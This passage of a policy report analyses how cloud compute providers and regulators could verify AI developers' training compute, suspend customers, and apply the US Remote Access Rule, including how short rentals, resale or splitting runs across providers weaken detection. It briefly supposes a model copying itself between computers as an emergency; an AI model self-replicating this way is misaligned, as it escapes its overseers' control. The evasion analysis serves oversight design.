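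None of the four laws appears to require a compute provider to confirm what a developer reports. Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using 20,000 H100s for 90 days. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the report is plausible. But suppose the provider billed the developer for 40,000 chips over the same period and measured 40% utilisation on all of them. Those chips would have performed about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which would exceed California's threshold if all that compute went into one model.

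The developer may have a good explanation, since the other 20,000 chips could have served customers or run experiments. Without reading the developer's code, the provider can check whether the two groups of chips exchanged large amounts of data at every training step, and whether the second group had steady traffic from outside users. If all the chips worked in sync for three months, the regulator has a good reason to ask for the developer's training logs. Otherwise, the developer's account is probably right.

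A regulator can use this comparison to find an understated number of chips or an unreported training run, but it needs auditors, employees or access to the model to learn whether the developer's safety tests were sound or whether it reported an accident honestly. An Illinois auditor could ask the developer to obtain usage records from its provider, which might be the simplest way to combine the two kinds of evidence without a new law.

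### From a question to a suspension

When the figures disagree, the provider should first ask the customer to explain. Many differences will have ordinary causes, such as idle chips or a wrong assumption about utilisation. If the customer's answer does not adequately explain the difference, the provider can preserve its records, watch the account more closely and refuse to supply more chips. It can then reduce the customer's capacity, stop a particular job or suspend the whole account. Heim and colleagues compare the milder measures to a bank's temporary hold on a payment.

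The provider can easily block an account, but it cannot block one particular model without seeing the customer's code. If the customer uses the same chips for training and for serving users, as Anthropic does, a suspension could also disconnect businesses that depend on its finished models. A provider should therefore find the smallest group of machines it can isolate, and check what else runs on them before stopping them.

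A wrongful suspension that idles 20,000 H100s, a moderate number, costs about $1 million to $1.4 million a day at $2 to $3 per chip-hour, before counting lost sales or late products. The law should require a written order from the regulator for any long suspension, with the reasons, the chips it covers and the date it expires. The customer should have time to save its work so that it can resume training later, and the provider should not delete any data during the dispute.

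Heim and colleagues recommend a process for appeal and corrective action. To be useful, an appeal needs to finish within days, because a company that wins after six months may have lost its place in the market. A provider should be able to suspend a customer without an order only in an emergency, for example if a model is copying itself from computer to computer. The regulator could then have a day or two to confirm the suspension or end it.

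In 2024, Heim and colleagues found no explicit US authority to make providers stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that someone might later misuse. The US government could restrict the accounts of foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity, but this power did not extend to risks from domestic developers. An American provider that wants to stop a domestic training run therefore has to rely mainly on its contract, so a mistaken suspension is risky for the provider too.

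### Providers with a stake in the customer

A provider is an unreliable source of information about a customer if it profits from that customer's success, as Amazon and Google do through their stakes in Anthropic and Microsoft does through its stake in OpenAI. Heim and colleagues warn that partners like these have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports, because both gain from fast progress.

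A provider that competes with its customer can have reasons to be too harsh as well as too lenient. Google, for example, could gain from suspending a rival developer such as Anthropic, or from learning when Anthropic's next model will be ready. The provider's compliance staff should be separate from its investment and model-development teams, and a regulator should decide on any serious suspension.

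The regulator could also reduce the provider's discretion by collecting raw billing and usage records automatically. A provider could still falsify them, but it would have to keep them consistent with invoices, electricity bills and equipment records, and several employees would probably notice. Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and perhaps licences for the providers themselves. They also raise the possibility of using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships, but that would take much longer and might deprive smaller developers of the money they need to compete with Google.

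When the developer owns the data centre, it can decide what goes into its internal records. They are still useful, especially if the developer must store them with an outside auditor before any dispute begins. Independent power measurement would help most here. Kimpson and colleagues designed their meter for an untrusted operator, and a company training one large model in its own building resembles their simulation more closely than a shared cloud does. A regulator could test the method there first, on training runs that the company has declared.

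## Applying the duties to customers who rent from abroad

A regulator can demand a provider's records only if it has jurisdiction over the provider. When a Chinese company rents NVIDIA chips from a Malaysian cloud company, the hardware may be the only American part of the deal. The United States therefore tries to control such rentals through export law, which still applies to American technology after it leaves the country.

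### How renting escaped the export controls

Export controls apply to items, meaning goods, software or technology. A company may need a licence to ship an item out of the United States (an export), to send it from one foreign country to another (a reexport), or to change its user or its use within a foreign country (an in-country transfer). Renting out a chip is not obviously any of these, because the chip stays in its rack while the customer sends in data and gets results back.

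BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that its rules did not cover rented computing, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. Nobody was renting AI chips by the thousand in 2009, so the advice mattered little until the United States restricted chip sales to China in 2022.

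The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reports that data centres in Southeast Asia could legally supply Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent until the United States acted in November 2026. Its example of the businesses the US government wanted to stop is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips and built data centres across the region.

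The AI Diffusion Rule would have set different licence terms for different groups of countries and controlled exports of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. That decision left a second loophole, because Chinese companies' offices outside China could apparently obtain the chips themselves. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes later Commerce Department guidance that it would enforce licence requirements for those offices. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

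The Remote Access Rule formally removes the Diffusion Rule's country tiers, its control on model weights and its special approvals for data centres. BIS kept the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to advanced chips that other countries make with American technology, according to National Law Review. Without that rule, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a Malaysian company installs in Malaysia might never come under US law.

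Under the Diffusion Rule, a licence depended mainly on where the chips were going and how many there were. Under the new rule's main control, it depends on who will use them. (The rule also has a separate licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.)

### What section 744.24 requires

The main control is in section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. BIS uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI because a recent executive order changed the government's terminology, so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip.

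A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer such chips if it knows they are destined for a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP (758 H100s) to companies from restricted countries. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. WilmerHale point out that the requirement also applies to American cloud companies' data centres abroad.

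The rule still covers chips built into a foreign-made server. Export law normally exempts a foreign product if American parts make up only a small share of its value, but a seller who knows of a prohibited use cannot rely on that exemption here. A seller also cannot use the standing exceptions that allow some other exports without a licence. BIS will decide each licence application case by case, with no presumption for or against approval.

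"Knowledge" is as broad here as in Commerce's 2024 proposal, so a supplier can have knowledge without being certain. A supplier that sells 5,000 chips to a new data centre whose only likely tenant is a Beijing company would probably have knowledge even if the tenant had not yet signed. BIS can also tell a company in writing that particular shipments need a licence, after which the company can hardly claim that it did not know.

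BIS includes access "to or for" a restricted-country company, so the rule can apply even when the computing power doesn't go directly to that company. Its explanation of the rule gives the example of a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Holland & Knight note that this increases the checking a supplier has to do. It also leaves unclear how much computing power counts. If a Korean developer rents 5,000 chips in Japan and one of its many clients is Chinese, BIS could count all 5,000 or only the capacity that serves the Chinese client. Counting them all would bring many ordinary AI companies under the rule.

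Data centres that share work count as linked even if their only connection is digital. A cloud company that lets a customer's job move between Tokyo and Osaka would probably have to add the two sites' capacity together. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies with several sites consider separating the capacity they sell to restricted-country customers from the rest, which would at least make that capacity easier to count.

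The duty continues after installation. If a data centre starts to supply restricted-country companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, and whoever holds the chips needs a licence. This applies even if the operator had no part in importing them. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement and tell it to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance, which makes it hard for the recipient to claim later that it didn't know the rule.

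Services already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. An application still pending then would apparently not be enough, so even an operator that applies promptly depends on how fast BIS decides.

An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale point out that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift. If the chips arrived lawfully and their use has not changed since, it is hard to find a new export or transfer that needs a licence. BIS can stop suppliers from shipping to an operator that ignores the deadline, so it is probably relying on the operator's need for more chips.

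The exemption for commercial recommender systems could be valuable to companies such as ByteDance, whose apps choose videos for their users. BIS considers these systems less of a security threat than other advanced AI. WilmerHale says the exemption applies when the data centre provides computing power only for a recommender system, while Holland & Knight apply the word "exclusively" to the computing power itself, which might allow one site to run an exempt service alongside other work. A large Chinese customer that wants both recommendations and a chatbot needs to know which reading BIS will use.

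### The two layers of checking

The chip seller has to check the data centre, which in turn checks its customers. Under a note to section 744.24, the seller should obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The seller therefore has to learn about companies it has no contract with.

BIS had used a milder form of this idea before. Its January 2026 rule on licensed chip sales to China required the recipient to have rigorous checks against unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). That requirement was a condition of particular licences, while the new duty also applies to sales that may turn out not to need a licence.

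The seller has to find out whether persons in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. This is broader than the test for a licence, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A French company with a 5% Chinese shareholder would have a stake to disclose, but its headquarters and ultimate parent would still be French. According to National Law Review, BIS wants the extra information to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

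Jones Day does not separate the two tests, and describes the licence requirement itself as covering companies that restricted-country persons own or control. A cautious supplier might follow that reading and turn away customers that do not need a licence. BIS could prevent this by stating how large a stake, or what kind of control, makes a Chinese investor the ultimate parent.

If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller has knowledge. The seller then has to resolve the doubt before it ships or apply for a licence. This is the strongest part of the scheme, because BIS may have no right to inspect a data centre abroad, but an operator that needs more chips has good reason to answer its supplier's questions. An operator that already has all the chips it needs has much less reason to cooperate.

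An honest operator may also be unable to answer, perhaps because its contracts promise confidentiality or because local privacy law protects its customers' owners. An operator with business in China could face conflicting demands from the US and Chinese governments, because China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 prohibits organisations from helping to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, and allows those companies to sue. A supplier could reduce the problem by asking for the number of chips that restricted-country customers use and an independent auditor's confirmation, though BIS would have to accept this as sufficient.

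### A data centre in Osaka

Suppose a Japanese company runs 4,000 H100s in Osaka and orders 1,000 more from a Taiwanese server manufacturer, which asks about the Japanese company's customers. One of them, a Tokyo software company, rents 600 of the chips and is wholly owned by a group headquartered in Hangzhou. The software company is registered in Japan and has Japanese staff, but it is still a restricted-country company because its ultimate parent is Chinese.

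The 600 chips come to about 9.5 million TPP, so the manufacturer can ship without a licence under section 744.24 if nothing suggests that the customer will exceed the threshold. But suppose the contract gives the customer an option on 300 more chips. Using the option would raise the total to 14.2 million TPP, and the manufacturer would have to judge how likely the customer was to use it. A careful manufacturer would probably apply for a licence or ask the operator to remove the option.

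Six months after delivery, the customer asks for 200 more chips, which would bring its total to 800, or 12.7 million TPP. The operator needs a licence to grant the request, even though it has never exported anything and the chips will not leave the building. Without a licence, it could offer at most 157 more chips.

If the operator refused to identify its customers, however, BIS would presume that the manufacturer knew of a prohibited use. The manufacturer could not ship any of the 1,000 chips until it had resolved the doubt or obtained a licence. This could happen even though no customer was over the threshold.

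The check is weaker if the software company is Japanese-owned but trains a model under contract for the Hangzhou group. BIS would still count the computing power as "for" a Chinese company. The manufacturer would find no link to the group in the ownership records, so the operator would have to ask its customer whom the work was for and rely largely on the answer.

### Whether an older rule already covered rentals

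BIS also claims that some of these rentals had needed a licence since 2023. Section 744.23(a)(3) requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. In explaining the new rule, BIS says this wording has always covered shipments to other companies too, if a restricted-country company was the real buyer or was the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre. A primary user is one that uses more than 50% of the total compute.

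The older section measures a customer's share of the site, while section 744.24 measures absolute capacity, so the two can give opposite results:

| Chips a Chinese company rents | TPP | Share of site | Section 744.24 | Section 744.23, as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 H100s | 9.5 million | 60% | Below the threshold | Covered |
| 800 of 5,000 H100s | 12.7 million | 16% | Covered | Not covered |
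| 3,000 of 5,000 H100s | 47.5 million | 60% | Covered | Covered |

BIS has a reasonable argument from the wording, since a data centre built for one Chinese tenant is, in ordinary English, "for" that tenant. But the 50% threshold does not appear in the 2023 text. When BIS published that text, it also invited comments on how it might deal with China's use of rented computing, which suggests that the text did not already do so. Its May 2025 guidance still tied the licence requirement for supplying Chinese model developers to knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use. National Law Review calls the new reading retroactive. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", though they seem weaker than that.

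At least one supplier was using a similar figure shortly before the rule came out. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that NVIDIA had told data centre operators earlier in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. This may mean that NVIDIA already knew how BIS read section 744.23, but it is not evidence that anyone read the section that way in 2023.

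BIS says that companies in violation should submit a voluntary self-disclosure. Deciding whether to do so is hard for a supplier that sold chips in 2024 to a data centre used mainly by Chinese customers. The civil penalty for an export violation can reach twice the value of the transaction, and a company that reports itself can usually expect a smaller penalty. But the supplier would be admitting to conduct that BIS's own advice had suggested was legal. If BIS brought a case, the supplier could argue that it had no fair notice of the rule, and that argument looks strong on this record.

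### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. The best legal argument for section 744.24 is that BIS is still regulating the chips. Governments have long restricted what buyers may do with exported items, and a data centre that starts using its chips for a prohibited customer has changed the chips' end use.

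WilmerHale doubts that this supports the whole rule, because BIS appears to be regulating a service that non-US companies provide to other non-US companies. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access through cloud services, which suggests that BIS thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

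An agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it already has, so BIS's support for the bill does not prove that it lacks this power, though it is awkward for BIS's position. The duty on chip sellers is the part of the rule most likely to survive a legal challenge, because the seller is shipping an item and BIS is controlling its end use. The duty on an operator that changes customers is less secure, though it fits the definition of an in-country transfer. The 90-day requirement for existing services is the most doubtful, because it applies to operators that may have changed nothing. A court could therefore reject that requirement and leave the duty on sellers in place.

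Companies may struggle to get the question before a court, because the 2018 act exempts export controls from most of the law under which companies challenge federal regulations. A company could still argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers, or raise the point in its defence if BIS tried to penalise it. Many suppliers will probably comply instead, because they need BIS's approval for other sales.

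The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen anyone outside BIS write a BIS rule. BIS's staff will have to interpret and enforce a text that other departments wrote, though this does not make the rule unlawful.

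### Chips inside the United States

The Chinese-owned software company from the example could try renting its 800 chips in Oregon instead of Osaka. National Law Review concludes that section 744.24 would not apply. A chip in an American data centre has never been exported, and an in-country transfer must occur in a foreign country. The note on customer checks likewise refers only to a "foreign data center".

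On this reading, a Chinese company needs permission to use 758 H100s in Japan but could rent 10,000 in the United States without a licence under the same section. Treating the two differently makes some sense, because American authorities can serve a warrant on a provider in Oregon, inspect its building and order it to preserve records. But they have to know which customer to investigate, and Commerce's unfinished 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers would have helped them work that out.

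BIS could not easily fix this by reinterpreting "export". The Remote Access Security Act would be a better basis, because a power to control remote access could apply whether or not a chip has crossed a border. Congress could also require American providers to identify and report large foreign customers, which would keep more of the business in the United States than requiring licences would.

### The case for the rule and the objections

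The main argument for the rule is that restricting chip purchases achieves less if the same company can rent the chips instead, since it can train a model just as well on rented hardware. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* quotes John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, who said the rule would close loopholes that China had exploited for years. BIS also cites possible uses of the models, including weapons development and cyber-espionage.

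The rule requires a licence, so it is less severe than the ban on rentals that Egan and Heim opposed in 2023. BIS could approve a Chinese hospital's project and refuse a military contractor's, or attach conditions to a licence. It is unknown whether BIS will approve many projects. If it refuses nearly all of them, the effect will be close to a ban, and Egan and Heim's warning that customers would move to Chinese hardware will apply.

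Industry mostly objects to the cost and uncertainty of compliance. A data centre that sells nothing to China may still have to investigate every customer's owners to satisfy its supplier. This is manageable for a site with twenty large tenants, particularly as the operator should already know who they are, but much harder for a public cloud with thousands of small accounts. The rule sets no minimum customer size for the checks because many small restricted-country customers could together exceed the threshold. BIS could exempt accounts with fewer than, say, eight chips from the ownership check, and limit their combined share of a site so that together they could not exceed the threshold.

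Companies also had no chance to comment before the rule took effect. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so companies must comply while they argue for changes. The most useful changes would be a clear method for counting indirect use, a definition of control, and a legal basis for the 90-day licences.

China objected within a day. Its Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports that the Foreign Ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was applying its law to dealings between other countries' companies. That fairly describes how the rule works, though the United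 States already claims the same jurisdiction over physical shipments of the chips.

The governments that host the data centres have been more cooperative. Malaysia's trade minister said data centre operators should comply with the US chip rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Malaysia's second finance minister played down the damage from the US curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, because the companies that run the country's largest data centres are mostly Western cloud providers that use much of the capacity themselves.

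The same article cites an estimate by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, that the restrictions could reduce the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. This is a worst case, in which data centres suffer six months of disruption and companies postpone a quarter of construction. The estimate also includes the effect of the separate country licences, so it does not measure the cost of checking remote customers alone.

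Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports that Singapore's government says it does not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but can facilitate American checks on companies there. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that it had already done this in June 2025, when US officials inspected Megaspeed's site.

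That inspection also shows that a visit can miss remote use. Officials can count the chips in a building and confirm that nobody has smuggled them to China, while a Chinese customer uses them openly over the network. To check compliance with section 744.24, they would need the operator's customer list, ownership records and usage data. Wong says that Singapore tracks how its data centres deploy their chips, which would be a good start if the tracking includes the companies that rent them.

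BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower standing in the export control system. These threats could persuade a small country to cooperate if it needs American chips. They could also make its government reluctant to report violations it finds, since a report might count as evidence that it had tolerated them. An agreement under which a country shares customer records and keeps its access to chips while it investigates would give it a better reason to look for violations.

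## What changes when capacity is rented for short terms or resold

Ownership checks, export licences and government reports take days or weeks. They suit a customer that signs for several years and uses the chips itself. When a customer rents chips for only a month, the provider and the regulator have less time to act. If it rents them from another developer with spare chips, they may have that developer's name instead of the customer's.

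### How far the market has moved

Nobody appears to publish how much AI computing power is sold as reserved, on-demand or spot capacity. One of the few relevant figures comes from CoreWeave, which reported in its 2025 listing prospectus that 96% of its 2024 revenue came from committed contracts, up from 88% in 2023. That figure is old. CoreWeave also depends on a few very large customers, so short rentals are probably more common at smaller clouds.

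For most of 2026, a shortage of chips pushed customers towards longer contracts. In April, Microsoft would rent out NVIDIA's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) only to customers that took at least 1,000 for a year, according to Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026). A thousand B200s total 36 million TPP, so even the smallest of these customers would have three times the limit in the Remote Access Rule. By October, established suppliers were asking for multi-year contracts with bigger down payments, and the price of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

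Some of this pressure eased in November. SpaceX cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12, according to a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, summarised in 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers were seeing AI start-ups with more servers than they could use. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* adds that one well-known start-up was reselling capacity even though it earned tens of millions of dollars a month. Another broker had expected developers to rent out their clusters between training runs.

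These accounts come from a few brokers and give no volumes. World Journal notes that three price indices had stayed fairly stable, which suggests that some developers hold too many chips while others still want more. But the indices mostly cover specialist clouds, so they might not reflect a change at Amazon or Microsoft.

Developers are also looking for smaller sites. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were exploring deals for existing data centres of 20 to 30 megawatts, according to a CNBC report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*. They wanted capacity quickly, mainly to run finished models, which they can spread over several sites. But a smaller site doesn't necessarily mean a shorter contract, and 20 to 30 megawatts is small only by these companies' standards. At Colossus 1's ratio of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a site this size would hold roughly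 14,000 to 21,000 chips. If they were all H100s on one fast network, they could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about five to seven months. A regulator would have to keep track of more data centre owners, but each owner's customer would still be easy to notice.

The large commitments have mostly survived. Anthropic still has its contract for about 460 megawatts from Nscale, and OpenAI's Stargate programme passed 10 gigawatts of commitments before the company announced another 11 in Georgia and Ohio. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that NVIDIA reduced its commitments to specialist clouds in November, but only from $36 billion to $32 billion. It also describes a planned $4.5 billion loan to CoreWeave that depends on a contract with Meta. A cloud company that rented by the month would find it hard to borrow that much, so most large clusters will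 probably keep a long-term tenant, though that tenant may not be the one using the chips.

### The SpaceX–Anthropic lease

Even the length of a contract can be hard to establish. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1, without giving a price or a term. NDTV (2026) reported that SpaceX's listing documents then gave a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or almost $45 billion in total. But on 28 May Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote that the deal was a 180-day lease, which either side could cancel after that with 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the chips back if computing power became very scarce, according to CNA.

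SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June largely reconciles these accounts. As Cape Fear Advisors report, Anthropic would pay for about 325,000 chips until May 2029, but after the first three months either side could end the lease by giving 90 days' notice. The lease would therefore last at least about 180 days, which is probably the period Musk was describing. On these terms Anthropic had firmly committed to at most $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline figure, and to somewhat less after a discount for the first two months.

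SpaceX had relied on this right to leave early when it argued to the SEC that it need not file the agreements. It also said that it had negotiated the termination clause partly to keep this flexibility. Nothing suggests that it wanted the clause in order to avoid filing, but the clause kept a rental of 325,000 chips out of the public exhibits.

Anthropic's October prospectus describes larger agreements with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, with a later exit. The price is about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. Neither side can give notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that the earliest exits are therefore in early April and at the end of May 2027. So in December 2026 the two companies were committed for only the next four to six months of agreements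 that may last until 2029.

SpaceX's report for the third quarter describes its cloud contracts as "typically three years and terminable by either party upon 90 days' notice". If a law applied only to contracts of a year or more, lawyers could argue about whether the three-year term or the 90-day notice period counted. The law should count the whole period for which the customer may use the chips, and all the capacity it may use, even if either side can end the contract early.

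SemiAnalysis reported, according to 钛媒体, that Anthropic will not renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX. SpaceX is offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 per chip-hour, roughly 23% below that week's market price. Some headlines claim that Anthropic has already returned the chips, but it may still be using them in the meantime. The timing is odd because neither agreement in the prospectus can end on notice before April. A shorter agreement may cover the H200s, or the two companies may have agreed to an early release. World Journal reports that Anthropic recently took over other surplus SpaceX capacity, so it is not leaving SpaceX altogether.

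### Who resells

Companies resell computing power in several ways, which leave different records. Vast.ai runs an online marketplace where owners of chips rent them out. *Amid an A.I. Chip Shortage, the GPU Rental Market Is Booming* (Observer, 2024) reports that Vast.ai listed 109 clusters in October 2024, some in their owners' garages. San Francisco Compute inspects data centres and rents out their capacity to customers ranging from NVIDIA to small start-ups. Hindustan Times reports that one site the company found appeared to be a converted chicken coop. Inspecting data centres protects the buyer but doesn't establish who the buyer is.

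A broker might introduce buyers and sellers without ever holding the capacity. Investors may become resellers too. The venture capital firm General Catalyst has considered a shared pool of chips for the start-ups it backs, according to Exame. A law that listed every kind of middleman would soon be out of date. A simpler rule would require whichever company gives a user access to the machines to identify that user.

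Under that test, a developer with surplus chips would become a provider. Suppose it has reserved 10,000 H100s for three years and sublets 6,000 of them for three months between training runs. At 40% utilisation, the subtenant could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European Union's threshold for a model with systemic risk. The original provider would record all of that computing under the developer's name. It would overestimate the developer's own computing and have no record of the subtenant, which might have trained a large model.

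The provider may not notice the change from its usage data either, because one company's training run looks much like another's. It might notice logins from new addresses, but a developer opening a new office would produce those too.

### Each duty under a short contract

Searching contracts and financial filings loses the most effectiveness, because spot customers order nothing in advance and companies can leave many short contracts out of their accounts. A customer could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a one-month rental that starts and ends between two quarterly reports.

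An identity check is much less affected, because a spot customer still has an account and a bill, and its owners are the same however long it rents. But providers are under pressure to hurry, because idle chips earn nothing and a provider that spends two weeks tracing a customer's owners may lose the sale to one that doesn't. Hindustan Times reports that start-ups desperate for chips increasingly sign with unreliable providers, some of which lack proper security. Such providers seem unlikely to check carefully for shell companies. Resale weakens the check more than a short term does, because the seller may be checking a company other than the one using the chips.

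A short contract does not by itself weaken a cumulative count of chip-hours, because seventy million chip-hours are the same amount of computing whether a customer uses them in a month or a year. Spot bills may be a better guide to use than reservations, since few customers rent by the hour and leave the chips idle, but reserved chips clearly can sit unused. Cast AI found that 95% of the GPU capacity that thousands of organisations had set aside was idle, according to Exame, though the figure may be high because Cast AI sells software for reducing wasted cloud spending.

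The count fails if the customer moves to another provider, because the new provider starts counting from zero. Developers regularly save a copy of a model during training so that they can resume after a fault, and they can use that copy to resume on another provider's chips.

Reporting works less well for short rentals because a training run can end before the report is due. Commerce's 2024 proposal gave providers 15 days to report on their own foreign customers and up to 30 days for a foreign reseller's customers. A 29-day run would be over by the later deadline. The government would still learn who had the model, which is useful, but too late to stop the training.

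Suspending a customer becomes legally easier but practically harder. A provider can withdraw spot capacity at short notice without breaking its contract, and Microsoft's policy is to take back even reserved servers if they sit idle for a few hours. Ending a long contract by giving the normal notice is often too slow. SpaceX's 90-day notice period is about three times as long as the 29-day run, so an emergency suspension would need a separate clause. NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026) describes an alleged clause that would let SpaceX reclaim the chips if Claude, Anthropic's model, "engages in actions that harm humanity". If the clause exists in those words, it is vague enough that the two companies could argue for months about what it covers.

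A short-term customer suspended by one provider can rent chips from another. Suspension therefore works only if other providers learn of it and can recognise the customer under another company name.

### One training run rented in three ways

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100 chip-hours at 40% utilisation. A customer could rent them in very different ways:

| Arrangement | Chips at each provider | Duration | Operations each provider would count |
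|---|---|---|---|
| One long reservation | 8,000 | One year | 10²⁶ |
| One short rental | 100,000 | 29 days | 10²⁶ |
| Ten providers | 800 | One year | 10²⁵ |

The duties work best on long reservations. When the customer signs, the provider can calculate how much compute the customer could use in total. It can then check the customer's owners before the chips start running and report to the government while most of the training is still to come. Even a quarterly report would arrive with about three-quarters of the work left. If the regulator finds a problem, it has months to ask questions before it needs to suspend anything.

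With the 29-day rental, the provider can work out the same total at signing, and an order for 100,000 chips is hard to overlook. But if the provider takes 15 days to report, the customer will already have done about half the training. If the regulator then spends two weeks on its questions, the training will be over by the time it has the answers.

The case is plausible, though few companies have 100,000 connected chips free for a month. The 50,000 H200s that SpaceX is offering have the same TPP rating as H100s, so they could complete the run in about 58 days if their network suits training. At $5 per chip-hour, the run would cost $350 million. SpaceX started looking for a tenant well before the chips were due to become free, which leaves time to check whoever rents them.

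The ten smaller orders are the hardest to detect, because the customer doesn't look unusual to any one provider. Each provider would count a tenth of the old American reporting threshold, or half of the threshold of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Egan and Heim proposed. Under their scheme, a provider might only warn the customer that it was getting close to the threshold, so all ten could follow the rules and still miss the run.

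Splitting the work does not excuse the developer from its own duties, however, because California and the European Union count all the computing that goes into a model, wherever it happens. An honest developer would therefore still report the full 10²⁶ FLOP, but the government loses an independent figure it could use to catch a dishonest one.

### A brief rental under the Remote Access Rule

The Remote Access Rule applies a capacity limit with no minimum rental period, so one hour of access to 800 H100s would apparently exceed it. A company that used 757 H100s for a whole year would stay under the limit, although it could do more than 8,000 times as much computing as the one-hour customer.

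The rule is strict about brief rentals because a limit that applied only after a month, for example, would allow very large jobs that finished sooner. But a licence application will usually take much longer than a brief rental. A Chinese company that wants 2,000 chips for a weekend will probably give up or rent fewer, so for short jobs the licence requirement works almost like a ban.

Short-term rental also leaves most of the checking to the data centre operator rather than the chip supplier. The supplier can ask about the data centre's present customers and signed contracts, but it can hardly know who will rent spot capacity there next year. The operator would need a licence before its restricted-country customers exceeded the limit. Since the rule covers access through an intermediary, as National Law Review points out, an operator that sells to a reseller may be liable for customers that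 only the reseller can identify.

An operator could comply by putting a real-time cap on the total capacity available to all restricted-country customers. Cloud companies already limit how many chips an account can use, so this should be technically simple once the operator knows who owns each account. BIS would still need to explain what "access" means for on-demand customers. If ten Chinese companies are each allowed to use 100 H100s, but together never use more than 300 at once, the operator could be counted as providing access to either 1,000 chips or 300.

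The 90-day deadline for existing services raises a similar problem. It applies to operators that already provide "significant" computing power to restricted-country companies, and WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "significant". If an operator's Chinese customers used 900 H100s on two nights in October and fewer than 200 the rest of the time, it is unclear whether the operator needs a licence to carry on as before.

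The result for the ten-provider run depends on whether the sites count as linked. Each provider's 800 H100s come to 12.7 million TPP, just over the limit, and a slightly slower run would need fewer chips and could stay under it. Together, the 8,000 chips come to about 127 million TPP. Holland & Knight describes linked sites as operating as a single pooled resource. Ten sites that train one model for one customer arguably fit that description, even if the customer connected them. But the ten operators might not know about each other, and BIS would then struggle to show that any of them had the required knowledge.

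### Why large training runs are hard to scatter

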